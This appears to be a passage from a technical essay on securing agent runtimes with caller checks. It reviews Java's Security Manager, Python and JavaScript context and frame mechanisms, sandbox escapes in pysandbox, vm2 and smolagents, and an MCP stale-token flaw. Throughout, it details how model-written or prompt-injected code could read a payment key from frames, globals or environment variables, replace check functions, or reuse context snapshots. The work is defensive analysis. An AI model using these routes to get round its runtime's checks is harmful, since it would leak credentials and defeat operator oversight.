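Many of these flaws are visible in the library's code before anyone attacks it, so researchers built tools to look for them. *From Stack Inspection to Access Control* (Besson, Blanc and colleagues, 2004) presents one for .NET. The tool takes a set of libraries and a description of the permissions that unknown, possibly hostile code will have. It builds a call graph, which shows which methods can call which others, and records the permissions in force along each path. A reviewer can query the graph for suspicious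 paths. The researchers ran the tool on large existing .NET libraries and proved the analysis correct in a formal model of .NET's access control.

The patent application *Reviewing the security of trusted software components* (Fournet, Gordon and Blanc, 2005) describes a closely related design, in which a symbolic component stands for every program the policy would let an attacker write. Queries can find risky permission grants, operations that some paths check and others don't, and problems that appear when a developer changes a library. An operator could review tool code in the same way before the model has written anything, by treating all future model-written programs as one unknown component with the permission "net".

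*A Security Policy Oracle* (2011) describes a tool that looks for errors in permission checks without a written policy. Several organisations have independently implemented the same standard Java library, and the tool compares which checks each version makes before a sensitive operation. A difference suggests that one version has left out a check or applied it wrongly. The tool can't find a mistake that all the versions share.

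Lerch built FlowTwist to find deputies that expose methods which check their immediate caller. It reports a path if an attacker can both control such a method's input and get its result. FlowTwist starts at the sensitive calls, follows inputs and results outwards at the same time, and drops any path that only one of the two can take. With 3,656 calls to examine, it finished in about ten minutes, while tracing every possible input forwards hadn't finished after six hours.

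Lerch ran FlowTwist on every public release of Java 6 and Java 7. It found exploitable flaws in ten classes, covering four CVE entries. Lerch had already known about two of the flaws. One of the flaws had been in the library's clipboard and drag-and-drop code for years, where few people would look for a security problem. FlowTwist also flagged a method that was safe only because a check never failed. A small change to that check could have made the method exploitable.

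For some releases, FlowTwist reported roughly 10,000 paths for a person to judge, although one decision about a method could dismiss hundreds of them. Lerch tested for missed flaws only with the two known cases, so how many the tool missed is unknown. Trusted method chaining is especially hard for such tools to detect because an attacker can write new classes that connect library methods in ways the library never does, and the standard ways of building a call graph leave those connections out.

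### Removing implicit elevation

Holzinger and colleagues tried to remove a cause of these flaws from Java 8. They had found that shortcuts made ordinary maintenance dangerous. A developer who adds a convenience method around a shortcut may expose the shortcut to all code, because the new method becomes the immediate caller and is trusted. One shortcut relied on its real caller being at an exact position on the stack, and the code included a warning to maintainers not to reorganise it.

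The rewrite had three steps:

1. A simple search found 86 methods that look at the call stack, and a manual review showed that 35 of them contained shortcuts.
2. The researchers removed the shortcut from 32 methods and deleted one obsolete method. They left the other two alone because the permission check itself used them, and removing their shortcuts sent Java into an endless loop.
3. A program then wrapped nearly all of the library's existing calls to the changed methods, 1,399 of them, in explicit grants, so that old applications would keep working.

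A convenience method that a developer adds later has no such grant, so an attacker who calls it gets a security error. The rewrite also stopped four known exploits that had reached the shortcuts through reflection, because the new grants cover only direct calls.

On 12 benchmark programs, the modified Java was at most 1% slower than the original. With the security manager on, the average call to a changed method took 6.18 microseconds instead of 3.80. The difference is small because a grant ends the stack walk early, much as a shortcut avoids it.

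However, the effect on known attacks was limited, since the four exploits came from a set of 48. The rewrite left out methods that load classes with their immediate caller's rights. These seem to include the common form of `Class.forName`, which many of the exploits relied on. The rewrite also preserved existing deputies, because the program wrapped their calls in grants too. Somebody would have to review every grant to find them. Some applications would need broader permissions than before, since Java's permission for reflection covers either all classes or none. Oracle was considering the change when the paper appeared, but later disabled the Security Manager altogether.

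*A Systematic Hardening of Java's Information Hiding* (Holzinger and Bodden, 2021) addresses attacks that reach private fields and methods. Its prototype blocked 84% of such attacks in a large sample, slowed programs by less than 2% on average, and remained compatible with existing code.

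## Caller checks in Python and JavaScript

Java has some other features that support stack inspection, such as private fields and type safety, but attackers still found ways around it. Most agent code runs in Python or JavaScript, which have less of this support, so Case 2, where model-written code calls `get_secret("PAYMENT_KEY")` itself, needs to be re-examined.

### What Python code can reach

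A caller check in Python would probably start with `sys._getframe`, which returns the running code's frame. Each frame links to its caller's frame, so the check can follow the whole stack. But Python's frames carry no permissions, so the check would have to infer where each frame's code came from, for instance from the file name stored with the code. Whoever compiles the code chooses that name. A model-written program that can call `compile` could give new code the payment tool's file name, and the check would then treat it as the payment tool.

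*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a Python design document, lists operations that may be worth monitoring for security. They include reading frames directly, replacing parts of existing types and functions, and accessing arbitrary memory through `ctypes`, a standard module for working with C libraries. Ordinary Python code can normally do all of these.

Even if the check finds the frame of the model's program and blocks its call to `get_secret`, as the rules of stack inspection require, the program still has several ways to get the key.

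One is the stack itself, because a Python frame gives access to its local variables. While the payment tool runs, the key is probably in one of those variables. If the tool calls the model's receipt formatter at that point, the formatter can get from its own frame to the tool's frame and read the key without any permissions. In Fournet and Gordon's calculus, D drops to {net} when the formatter starts, and that is enough because no program in the calculus can look inside another function's frame.

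The key may also be in a module. Python keeps a module's functions and variables in a dictionary that other code can read and change, and a leading underscore marks a name as private only by convention. Each function has a reference to the globals of the module that defined it, so a program that receives only `pay_invoice` can reach everything else in the payment tool's module. Functions also expose the variables in their closures, so putting the key in a closure doesn't hide it from other Python code in the same process.

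The program could also disable the check. If `get_secret` calls a function named `check_callers`, Python looks up that name on every call. Once model-written code has replaced `check_callers` with a function that does nothing, `get_secret` releases the key to any caller. An operator could write `get_secret` in C to make it harder to modify, but the payment tool would still be Python code and have to receive the key.

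Finally, there may be another copy of the key, for instance in an environment variable.

The check stops a program that requests the key by mistake and makes no further attempt, but it can't stop one that follows injected instructions to look for the key elsewhere. Even a model that is only trying to finish its task might print the environment while debugging the refusal, which would put the key in its context.

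### The same check in JavaScript

JavaScript hides values better than Python does. Other code in the process can't read a function's closure variables without a debugger, so a payment tool can keep its key in a closure and give model-written code only the function. But Node.js, the program that usually runs JavaScript outside a browser, makes environment variables available through a global object, so a key stored in an environment variable is as exposed as it is in Python.

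The call stack is harder to use in JavaScript. V8, the JavaScript engine in Node.js, normally supplies the stack as a text trace attached to an error object, and by default the trace has only the ten most recent frames. If model-written code reaches `get_secret` through more than ten trusted calls, its frame is missing from the trace and the check passes. The runtime can raise the limit, but other code can lower it or replace the function that formats the trace.

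Programs running in the same JavaScript environment also share their built-in functions and can normally replace them. Suppose the payment tool sends the key to the payment service with the global `fetch` function, and a model-written program has already replaced `fetch`. The replacement receives the key during the next legitimate payment, after `get_secret` has checked its caller and returned.

### Who can set and reset a context variable

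A context variable avoids the problems with file names and short traces. It gives the same result as a stack walk if the runtime updates D at every call and nothing else can change the variable. In Python, other code can change it.

In Python's *contextvars* documentation, `set` and `reset` are ordinary methods, and a variable has no owner. `set` returns a token that stores the variable's earlier value in a readable attribute, and `reset` uses the token to restore that value. Code that has never received the variable can call `copy_context()`, which returns all the variables set in the current context with their values. A model-written program could find the permission variable there and set it to {pay, mail, net}. The program could also read a key stored in a context variable, so a runtime shouldn't put the key in one.

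A program can also change its permissions without calling `set`. In Python, any code can create an empty context and run a function inside it, where the permission variable has its default value. If the developer chose "all permissions" as the default so that startup code would work, the function gets all of them. The default should be no permissions. Code can also save a copy of its current context and enter it later, from any thread, so a callback that ran while D included "pay" can use the copy to regain "pay".

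Even a correctly copied context may share data, because *contextvars* copies each variable's reference to its value, not the value itself. In *Enabling thread_inherit_context and context_aware_warnings by default on both builds*, a 2026 discussion among Python's developers, one participant describes a bug this caused in the `decimal` module. The module kept its settings in a modifiable object, which threads and tasks with copied contexts then shared. A runtime that stored D as a modifiable set would have the same bug. If one task added "pay" to the set, other tasks sharing that set would get it too.

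Node.js keeps such values in `AsyncLocalStorage` objects. Its documentation describes each object as independent, and no public function lists them all. A runtime can therefore keep its own object in a closure so that model-written code can't set the value directly, which is an advantage over Python.

It doesn't prevent model-written code from reusing a value that the code can't read. Any code that can import `AsyncLocalStorage` can call `AsyncLocalStorage.snapshot()`, which captures the current values and returns a function that runs other code under them. In an example from Mintlify's copy of the Node.js documentation, a snapshot taken while the value is 123 still gives 123 inside a scope where the value is 321. If the payment tool calls the receipt formatter while D still includes "pay", the formatter can take a snapshot and use it to call `get_secret` later, so the runtime has to reduce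 D before the formatter starts.

### Tasks, callbacks and threads

A value can also end up in the wrong place without any interference, because it follows different rules depending on how the work starts. In Python:

| How the work starts | Context it runs in |
| --- | --- |
| Direct function call, including a callback | The caller's current context |
| Callback scheduled on the event loop | The context of the code that scheduled it, unless that code supplies another |
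| New asynchronous task | A copy of its creator's context, unless the creator supplies another |
| New thread, standard build | An empty context |
| New thread, free-threaded build | A copy of the context of the code that started it |
| Job in a thread pool | The worker thread's context |

Under the rule for tasks in Python's documentation, restricted code can start a task in a context of its choice. The difference between the builds depends on a startup option. According to Python's guide to the free-threaded build, in which several threads can run Python code at once, the option is on by default in that build. An operator who changes builds may therefore change which code can get the key.

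Thread pools are the least predictable. A pool runs jobs on a set of worker threads and creates a worker only when a job needs one. *Make `ThreadPoolExecutor` propagate context at `submit()` time* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a short script run on Python 3.14.6. The script sets a variable to different values and submits jobs that read it to two pools. One pool created its worker before the script set the variable, and the other created its worker while the variable was B.

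| Pool and value at submission | Job reads, inheritance off | Job reads, inheritance on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing worker, A | unset | unset |
| Existing worker, B | unset | unset |
| Worker created under B, B | unset | B |
| Worker created under B, C | unset | B |

With inheritance on, the worker keeps B permanently. In an agent runtime, a worker created during a payment could keep "pay" and later run a job for model-written code. With inheritance off, every job gets the default, so a safe default makes the payment tool's own jobs fail. The fix is to copy the context when code submits a job and run the job inside the copy. Python's `asyncio.to_thread` does this, and Dask's developers wrote their own pool to do it for their parallel computing library.

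Node.js has similar traps. `run(store, callback)` sets a value for the length of the callback, but a value set with `enterWith(store)` lasts until the surrounding asynchronous scope ends, as *The context model* explains for users of the Warlock.js web framework. If a runtime used `enterWith` to add "pay" for one payment, later code in the same scope would have it too.

Upgrades can also change the behavior. The bug report *Memory leak with Node.js 24 due to AsyncContextFrame + enterWith()* traces the leak to such a change. An `AsyncResource`, which represents a pending operation, now keeps the values from when it was created and ignores later calls to `enterWith`. If a runtime created the object first and reduced D afterwards, it would run the callback with the old permissions.

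OpenReplay's *Keeping Context Across Async Calls in Node.js* warns that values can also disappear with older callback-based interfaces and with promises (objects that stand for future results) that aren't JavaScript's own. In Cloudflare's version of the feature, code can deliberately run a function outside the context, where the value is `undefined`. `get_secret` has to withhold the secret when the value is missing, even though some legitimate payments will then fail.

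### A request handled under the wrong identity

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools on a server. In its Python software development kit (SDK), tool code can call `get_access_token()` to find out whose request it is handling. When a request arrives, a layer in front of the tools puts the authenticated user in a context variable, which `get_access_token()` reads. The code is in MCP's *auth_context*.

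In a report on the project's issue tracker, maxisbey, in *get_access_token() returns stale token in stateful streamable-HTTP sessions*, showed that the function could return the wrong token. It happens like this:

1. Request 1 arrives with token A and opens a session. The front layer sets the variable to A in the task that handles the request.
2. That task starts a background task to serve the whole session. The background task gets a copy of the context, including A.
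3. The background task starts a handler for request 1. The handler inherits A, which is correct.
4. Request 2 arrives in the same session with token B. The front layer sets the variable to B, but only in request 2's own task.
5. Request 2's task puts its message in a queue. The background task picks it up and starts a handler, which inherits A.
6. The handler calls `get_access_token()` and receives A.

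If A belonged to a manager who is allowed to make payments and B to a clerk who is not, a payment tool that relied on this function would make payments the clerk requested. The project's existing test did not expose the fault because it ran the handler in the same task as the front layer, so the message never crossed the queue.

A session normally has only one user, so the handler gets that user's old token. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same SDK. Before version 1.27.2, a server accepted requests on an existing session from any authenticated client that knew the session's ID. An intruder who found the ID in a log could have combined the two flaws to make a tool treat the intruder's request as coming from the session's creator. With the fix, the server records who created each session and answers everyone else as if the session didn't exist.

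Kludex (2026), in *Propagate contextvars.Context through anyio streams without modifying SessionMessage*, changed the SDK to capture the sender's context with each message and start the handler in that context, mainly to keep track of requests for monitoring. An early version passed an asynchronous function to `Context.run`. This had no useful effect, because calling such a function only prepares its body to run later, in another context. A runtime author could make the same mistake with permissions. The code would appear to run a model-written function in a restricted context, but its body would run with the permissions of the surrounding task.

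maxisbey preferred to remove `get_access_token()` and give each handler its request as an explicit argument, which the SDK could already do. Version 2 of the SDK moves in this direction. According to Model Context Protocol's description of the new version, a similar function called `get_context()` is gone, and handlers declare a context parameter instead. The protocol revision of July 2026 also removes the session on which the example depends, as Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2* explains.

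The same fault occurred in FastMCP, a separate Python framework for MCP servers. *Fix get_access_token() returning stale token after OAuth refresh* (jlowin, 2025) repaired it by checking the current request before the context variable. Model Context Protocol's documentation for C# describes a similar problem with one older type of connection, where tool code may read user details from the start of the connection.

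FastMCP had other problems with values that followed a task or failed to follow it. In versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.3, tool code that contacted another MCP server could send it the incoming request's credentials, according to the security company Aikido. carterthayer's *ValueError in Dependency.__aexit__ when concurrent Docket background tasks share a default instance* describes background tasks that finished their work and then failed while resetting a context variable, because the reset token came from a different context. The job queue treated them as failed and ran them again. A task that paid a supplier could have paid twice. According to FastMCP's documentation, if FastMCP can't save the context for a background task, the task still runs and the helper functions return `None`. A caller check that treats `None` as "no restriction" would then release the key.

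### Attempts to restrict Python from inside

Using context variables carefully doesn't help if model-written code can change them or read the key from a frame. To prevent that, the runtime would have to restrict what Python code can do, and Python's developers have a long history of trying to add such restrictions.

Python once included two modules for restricting untrusted code. `rexec` limited which built-in functions and modules the code could use, and `Bastion` wrapped an object so that the code could use only some of its methods. Changes to Python's class system then created security holes in `rexec`. The developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3 and removed them in Python 3.

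*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) gives the best account of a later attempt. In 2010 a developer called Tav published a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code, and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they soon did. Stinner still thought the idea was promising and spent three years adding protections in a project called pysandbox.

Within three months of the first release, someone found that untrusted code could change the dictionary of built-in functions and escape. Stinner blocked the usual ways of changing dictionaries, but someone found another. In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two more flaws in less than a day. In one, Python's error messages revealed lines from any file on the disk. In the other, untrusted code used the record of an error to reach the frames of trusted code, and from there its global variables.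 The receipt formatter can reach the payment key through the same kind of flaw.

Stinner gave up on pysandbox for two reasons. First, the sandbox depended on too much code. A single bug anywhere in Python could defeat it, and just two directories of Python's source contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Second, the protections made ordinary programs hard to write, because they forbade even deleting an entry from a dictionary. Stinner concluded that developers should put the whole Python process in an external sandbox, and this advice now appears on the project's page.

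The argument came up again in 2016, when another developer invited people to break a restricted version of Python. *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016) quotes Stinner's reply that a sandbox may look tiny from inside even though the code behind it is huge. Access to strings alone brings in about 20,000 lines of C.

PEP 578 introduced audit hooks, which are functions that Python calls before certain operations, such as importing a module or reading a frame. A hook can stop the operation by raising an error, so a runtime could try to protect a caller check by using a hook to block model-written code from reading frames. But PEP 578 explicitly distinguishes hooks from sandboxing. According to the proposal, past sandboxes failed because normal Python programs need the same functions that a sandbox has to restrict. For example, a sandbox that removes the ability to compile text also prevents Python from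 importing ordinary modules.

A security contest in 2021 nonetheless used hooks to build a sandbox, and contestants reported their escapes to Python's security team. Stinner, posting as vstinner (2021), attributed this to a misunderstanding of what the hooks are for. Python's *gh-87604* added a warning to the documentation that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from Python. Operators have to add hooks meant for security from C before Python starts, and also remove modules such as `ctypes`.

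Hooks are better suited to detection. Dower argues that detecting an intrusion matters more than blocking it early, because blocking drives attackers towards methods that are harder to notice. An operator could log each time code reads stack frames and investigate when a model-written program does it, but by then the program might already have the key.

### vm2 and escapes from agent tools

JavaScript's best-known attempt is vm2, a library that runs untrusted code inside a Node.js process. Its developers tried to control every object that passed between the untrusted code and the host program. After a series of escapes in 2022 and 2023, the maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced that he was ending the project. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert*, development resumed in late 2025.

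New escapes from vm2 were still being found in 2026. In January, heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported that attackers could bypass vm2's filtering of callbacks attached to promises. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), published in May, describes an attack that gave sandboxed code the host's `process` object, including any keys in its environment variables. The attack worked only on Node.js 25, and the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.10.5. Another escape published the same day, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026), used a recently added type of error. As with `rexec`, additions to the language had created escape routes that the sandbox's developers hadn't planned for. The flaw in OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026), published in August, let sandboxed code run any command on the host and has a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

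vm2 has therefore needed repeated emergency fixes, which also affect products that include it. Red Hat, for example, updated its Ansible Automation Platform to address another vm2 flaw, listed in GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* (2026). Even an operator who keeps vm2 up to date has no good reason to trust it to protect a payment key in the same process.

Tools that run model-written code have had the same kind of flaw. CVE-2025-5120, recorded in 2025, let code escape the in-process interpreter in version 1.14.0 of Hugging Face's smolagents. The code could misuse modules and functions on the approved list to run anything on the host. Version 1.17.0 fixed it. The workflow tool n8n had a comparable flaw, CVE-2025-68668, in a component that ran users' Python code. Version 2.0.0 fixed it and runs Python in a separate task runner by default.

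### Withholding references instead of checking callers

These failures don't prove that two programs can never share a process safely. In the discussion after Stinner's announcement, Fijalkowski (2013) wrote in *The pysandbox project is broken* that the sandbox for PyPy, another implementation of Python, did work. It runs untrusted code in a separate interpreter process, and a controlling program handles every request to the operating system, so little code needs careful review. Stinner had already accepted that argument in *Sandboxing Python* (2012), but pointed out that many people still used the standard implementation. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, trusted only operating system protections and considered even Lua, a much smaller language, hard to secure inside a process.

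Hardened JavaScript applies the idea within one process. It freezes the built-in objects that programs share, so no program can replace their methods. It then runs untrusted code in a compartment with its own global object, which contains only what the host put there. Together with JavaScript's private closures, these measures allow the approach Hardy favored, in which code can use a resource only if someone has given it a reference.

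In the running example, the host would give the model's program a `payInvoice` function and nothing that leads to `get_secret`. The call in Case 2 then fails because the name doesn't exist, so the runtime doesn't need to check the stack or a context variable. The payment tool doesn't need a grant either. But the model's program still chooses the payee and the amount, so `payInvoice` has to check them. The host must also make sure its functions never return an object that leads back to the runtime. Many of the Java exploits reached restricted classes through such objects.

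The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses Hardened JavaScript to run third-party plug-ins, and wallets attract skilled attackers. The library has had at least one serious hole, CVE-2023-39532. A flaw in how it recognized one form of `import` could give a program in a compartment access to the host's modules. The maintainers corrected the check. Compartments don't stop a program from using up the process's memory or running forever, and a bug in the JavaScript engine could still expose the key.

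A small interpreter with its own objects gives stronger separation. Figma, a design tool with third-party plug-ins, at first used a library that worked much like compartments. After researchers found escapes in 2019, Figma moved the plug-ins to QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, a format that confines a program to its own block of memory. A plug-in's objects then exist only inside the interpreter, and the plug-in has no direct references to the host's objects. The smolagents interpreter is also small, but it works with ordinary Python objects, whose attributes can lead back to the rest of the process. An operator choosing an interpreter for model-written code should therefore check whether the code ever receives any of the host's objects.

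## Why Java gave up its Security Manager

Java could support stack inspection better than Python or JavaScript can, but its maintainers disabled it. Since version 24 of the Java Development Kit (JDK), nobody can turn on the Security Manager, which ran the permission checks. Some of the maintainers' reasons come from the size of Java's library and mostly don't apply to an agent runtime with a single `get_secret` function. The others come from basing permission decisions on the calling code, so they apply to an agent runtime too.

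### From applets to every program

Java 1.0 introduced the Security Manager to contain applets. In *JEP 411*, the proposal that began its retirement, Mullan (2021) explains that the first version let code on the local machine do anything but stopped applets from using files or the network. Java's library had only eight `java.*` packages then, so its developers could realistically put a call to the Security Manager before every sensitive operation.

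The distinction between local code and applets grew more complicated. Signed applets got the same access as local code, and Java 1.1 let local code reach far more than before by adding database connections, reflection, serialization and calls to objects on other machines. Java 1.2 therefore treated all code as untrusted by default, and users granted specific permissions to specific code. In theory, a library on the user's disk could now have fewer rights than an applet from the internet.

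After this redesign, the Security Manager still had to contain hostile code, but it also had to limit the damage from bugs in non-malicious code. The need to contain hostile code shrank when applets disappeared. Oracle removed the browser plug-in from its JDK in 2018, and OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes* record the removal of the applet programming interface.

The maintainers withdrew the Security Manager in stages:

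| Release | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Java 12 | Users can forbid programs to install a Security Manager while running |
| Java 17 | Java marks the Security Manager for removal and prints a warning when a program uses it |
| Java 18 | Programs can't install one while running unless the user allows it |
| JDK 24 | Nobody can enable one, at startup or later |
| JDK 25 | Java marks more permission classes for removal |

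The JDK 24 change went into Java's source code in November 2024. Mullan (2024) estimates in *Integrated* that about 95% of the change was edits to tests and specifications. For JDK 25, Mullan's *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* excludes `AllPermission`, which represents all permissions, from deprecation because application servers such as WildFly use it for other purposes.

The Security Manager's methods still exist, although they no longer protect anything. OpenJDK's *Deprecated API* list for JDK 26 includes them among the elements due for removal. JDK 27 came out on September 15, 2026. InfoQ (2026) lists nine main features in that release and six planned at the time for JDK 28, due in March 2027, and none of them removes the methods. The highlights in Mullan's *JDK 27 Security Enhancements* (2026) concern cryptography. The maintainers still plan to remove the methods but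 have said only that they will do so in "a future release".

Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* describes what the leftover methods do, which is useful to anyone writing a caller check. The few libraries that supported the Security Manager typically looked it up first and ran a permission check only if it was present. In JDK 24 the lookup always returns null, so these libraries skip the check and continue. A library that calls the permission check directly always gets a security error.

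Skipping the check is less dangerous because Java stops with an error at startup if the operator tries to enable a Security Manager on the command line. A program whose operator relied on the checks therefore won't run unprotected. An agent runtime could likewise stop at startup if its operator has asked for a caller check that isn't available.

### What it took to read the clock

In *JEP 486*, the proposal behind the JDK 24 change, Mullan and Buckley use a harmless operation to show how much work the Security Manager caused. An application without permission to read files calls `LocalDateTime.now()` to get the current time, which requires Java's `java.time` code to read a time-zone database file that belongs to the JDK.

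The table follows the permission to read that file through the call, using Fournet and Gordon's rules:

| Step | Does this code's label include the permission? | In force without a grant | In force with a grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | no | no | no |
| `java.time` code | yes | no | no |
| Grant in `java.time` | yes | (none) | yes |
| File-reading code | yes | no | yes |
| Permission check | | fails | passes |

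Without the grant, the application can't get the time. Its developer could fix this by giving the application permission to read the file, but would first have to discover that Java's clock reads a file. Any other library between the application and the clock would need the permission too. With the grant, only `java.time` needs it. Like the grant in `readVersion`, this one is safe because the caller doesn't choose the file.

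According to Mullan and Buckley, over 1,200 methods in Java's library had to override the rule by raising their own rights in this way, and over 1,000 had to check for permission. Somebody had to judge whether each override was safe, and a wrong judgement could let an attacker turn library code into a confused deputy, as the exploits did.

The group responsible for Java's core libraries had to review every change to any of these methods and design every new feature with the Security Manager in mind, even though almost nobody turned it on. Java's developers had written about 4,000 tests for it since Java 1.0. Mullan and Buckley expected to delete more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

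Mullan adds that permissions could combine in surprising ways. Some let code perform a series of operations that were each safe but together should have required a stronger permission. Reviewing each method separately could miss this.

### Policies that few developers finished

Turning on the Security Manager turned on all its checks at once. In Mullan's example, a developer wants to stop an application from reading files outside one directory. Granting permission to read that directory isn't enough, because the Security Manager also blocks other actions that need permission, such as writing files, and the application almost certainly does some of these. The developer can't write a rule that allows everything except reading other files, so they must work out every permission the application needs. Mullan calls this model brittle.

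The stack rule then makes the list longer. If an application uses a library that opens network connections, the application's developer must give both of them the permission, because every frame needs it, even if the application never opens a connection itself. The library's author can prevent this with a grant, but Mullan thinks most developers weren't interested in learning to use grants safely. Often the easiest solution was to give the code `AllPermission`.

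Mullan and Buckley report that, in their experience, most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager granted all permissions to their own code, though they don't give a count. Code with every permission passes every check, so these applications took on the overhead of stack inspection for little benefit.

Peter Firmstone, who opposed the removal, describes a similar experience in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*. In this account, developers start by running their program and adding each permission it needs to the policy file. Most give up at that stage, partly because small syntax errors cause further trouble. The most determined finish the file, discover how much the checks slow their program down, and switch the Security Manager off.

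Firmstone's remedy is a tool that records the permissions a program uses:

1. The developer runs the program with the tool in place of the normal Security Manager, logs in as one kind of user and performs that user's tasks.
2. The tool writes a new policy file containing only the permissions those tasks needed.
3. The developer reads the file and deletes any permission that a library shouldn't have, such as a connection to an unknown address.
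4. The developer runs the program again with the normal Security Manager, and checks that other users can't do the same tasks.

Firmstone recommends a separate policy for each Java release, because the same task can need different permissions in different releases.

A recording includes only what happened during the trial. *Generating Stack-based Access Control Policies* points out that testing can't cover everything a program might do, so a legitimate operation may fail later because nobody tried it. The new policy will also allow any connection a hostile library opened during the trial, unless the developer spots it in step 3.

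The method in *Generating Stack-based Access Control Policies* analyses a program's code without running it. In its example, a program for students and a program for faculty use the same library function to connect to their own servers. The analysis traces the pieces of each server's address through the code to work out the full address each program will use. It also tracks which program made which call, so it gives each program permission to connect only to its own server. The library writes to a log file under a grant, so neither program needs permission to write to that file.

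The analysis has to allow for every way a program might run, so its policy may still include permissions that the program never uses. The paper works through this small example but reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how well the method works on large applications.

A policy generator may also be unsuitable for an agent because it is designed to find permissions that let the program pass every check. If an operator applied it to a model-written program that has no grant and calls a payment tool, every frame on the call stack would need "pay". The generated policy would therefore give "pay" to the model-written program, which could then fetch the key directly.

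### How slow the checks were

According to Mullan, the access-control algorithm was often unacceptably slow, which is why the Security Manager was always off by default for programs started from the command line. *JEP 411* contains no measurements to support this. Firmstone agrees that the checks could be slow but mainly blames the part of Java that looked up permissions in the policy, and offers a faster replacement. If Firmstone is right, much of the delay came from Java's implementation, and the maintainers could have reduced it without giving up stack inspection.

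A single check seems to take little time. Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues timed library calls with the Security Manager on, and the calls took only a few microseconds on average, including their work besides the check. Such delays might noticeably slow a program that opens thousands of files or connections, and a large server running many threads could have further problems that don't appear in a small benchmark.

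The few microseconds a check takes hardly matter for `get_secret`, because an agent might request a payment key a few times in a task, and each payment involves a network request that takes far longer. Carrying permissions along with every call, as the prototype of Wallach, Appel and Felten did, would add more overhead.

### What the low adoption shows

Hardly anyone used the Security Manager. Mullan counts only a handful of applications and frameworks that came with policy files, such as Elasticsearch and the web server Tomcat. Some others, including the programming environment NetBeans, installed their own Security Manager for narrower purposes, such as preventing a plug-in from shutting down the program.

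The number fell further after Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal. According to Mullan and Buckley, projects including Tomcat and the build tool Ant dropped support for it. Jakarta EE, a set of standards for business applications in Java, no longer required applications to support it. Mullan and Buckley knew of no new project that supported it.

Dropping support for the Security Manager could still take some effort. The developers of Apache Kafka, a system for moving streams of data between programs, wanted to do it before Java did, so that users could upgrade Java without special preparation. Kafka's *KIP-1006* explains why they couldn't do it immediately. Kafka 4.0 had to run on Java 11, where the Security Manager wasn't yet marked for removal, and on Java 17, which lacked the replacement for a related feature called `Subject`.

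Java's `Subject` class stored a user's identity in the same security context that Java used for stack inspection, so that code further down the call chain could look it up. Even programs that never enabled the Security Manager could therefore depend on part of it. Agent frameworks now use context variables to make a user's identity available down the call chain.

Mullan and Buckley also point out that the warnings in Java 17 and later releases caused hardly any discussion, and infer that the Security Manager had become almost completely irrelevant to current Java developers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an organisation that relied on the Security Manager had a good reason to stay on Java 8 or 11, where the warnings never appear. Mullan and Buckley themselves expect some cautious organisations will never upgrade to JDK 24.

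The evidence that few people used the Security Manager is still convincing, since Firmstone also describes most developers giving up. It suggests that a caller check will fail in practice if every operator has to write and maintain a detailed policy. An agent framework could spare operators some of that work by labelling model-written code automatically and turning the check on by default. The evidence doesn't show how well stack inspection protected the programs whose developers did write a careful policy.

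### Attacks that arrive as data

Mullan reports that the Security Manager could do nothing about 19 of the 25 entries on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. One of Mullan's examples is an attack on programs that read XML, a text format for structured data. An XML document can refer to an outside resource, which the program's own trusted code may then fetch. Like the email in Case 1, the document is only data, so it has no frame on the stack.

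The figure counts types of weakness, so it doesn't mean that the Security Manager would have missed 76% of attacks. The list covers software in general, not agents. But Mullan and Buckley argue more broadly that most modern threats involve malicious data, which the Security Manager is badly suited to stop. They expected its removal to free developers to work on defences against such data.

Java already had some of these defences. Java 9 introduced filters that can reject serialized data before the program turns it into objects. In JDK 23, an operator can supply a configuration file that stops XML processing from opening outbound connections. Both defences apply when a program interprets the data, regardless of which code made the call. An agent runtime could do something similar with per-call authorization, which checks each tool call and its arguments against a policy before the tool runs.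 For a payment, the policy could require the payee to be on a list of approved suppliers.

### What the opponents wanted to keep

Firmstone's main concern is the principle of least privilege, under which users and code get only the access they need. Most Java programs contain libraries written by other people, and Firmstone argues that these shouldn't be able to read arbitrary files or send information about users over the network. Without the Security Manager, every library runs with the full permissions of its process. An attacker who gets into the process through some other flaw can load new code that has the same permissions.

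Firmstone argues that limited permissions reduce the damage after something else has gone wrong. Firmstone doesn't present the Security Manager as a reliable sandbox, and concedes that serialization and XML parsers broke Java's original sandbox.

This has some force for Case 4, where hostile code sits inside a trusted tool. Suppose an operator installs a library that turns invoices into PDF files, and the library tries to steal the payment key. Its call to `get_secret` would succeed without a caller check, but fails with one if the library's label has no permissions. The payment tool in Case 4, however, needs "pay" and "net" for its ordinary work, and those permissions let it fetch the key and send it to the tool's author.

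Other Java users wanted a narrower replacement. On an OpenJDK mailing list, Loïc Mathieu sketched a block of code in which a plug-in couldn't start threads or processes, shut down the program, or open files outside its working directory. An agent developer might want the same for model-written code. Buckley (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, replied that the maintainers regarded Mathieu's idea as intercepting calls to Java's library, and referred to the explanation in *JEP 486*.

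There, Mullan and Buckley report that they designed and tested several ways to intercept calls. They found that people wanted too many different things, and the library group didn't want to maintain an open-ended collection of interception points forever. They also warn that malicious code has countless ways around interception. They found that developers could usually solve the problem outside the JDK, for instance by changing a program's source code or rewriting its compiled code as Java loads it. Their example of the second technique replaces every call to `System.exit` with an error.

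The maintainers had considered keeping only the permission checks, without policy files, so that programs could log or block access to resources. Mullan rejected this because developers would still have had to learn the whole system just to monitor a program. Mullan thought improving the Security Manager was impractical, and leaving it alone would not have reduced the maintenance work.

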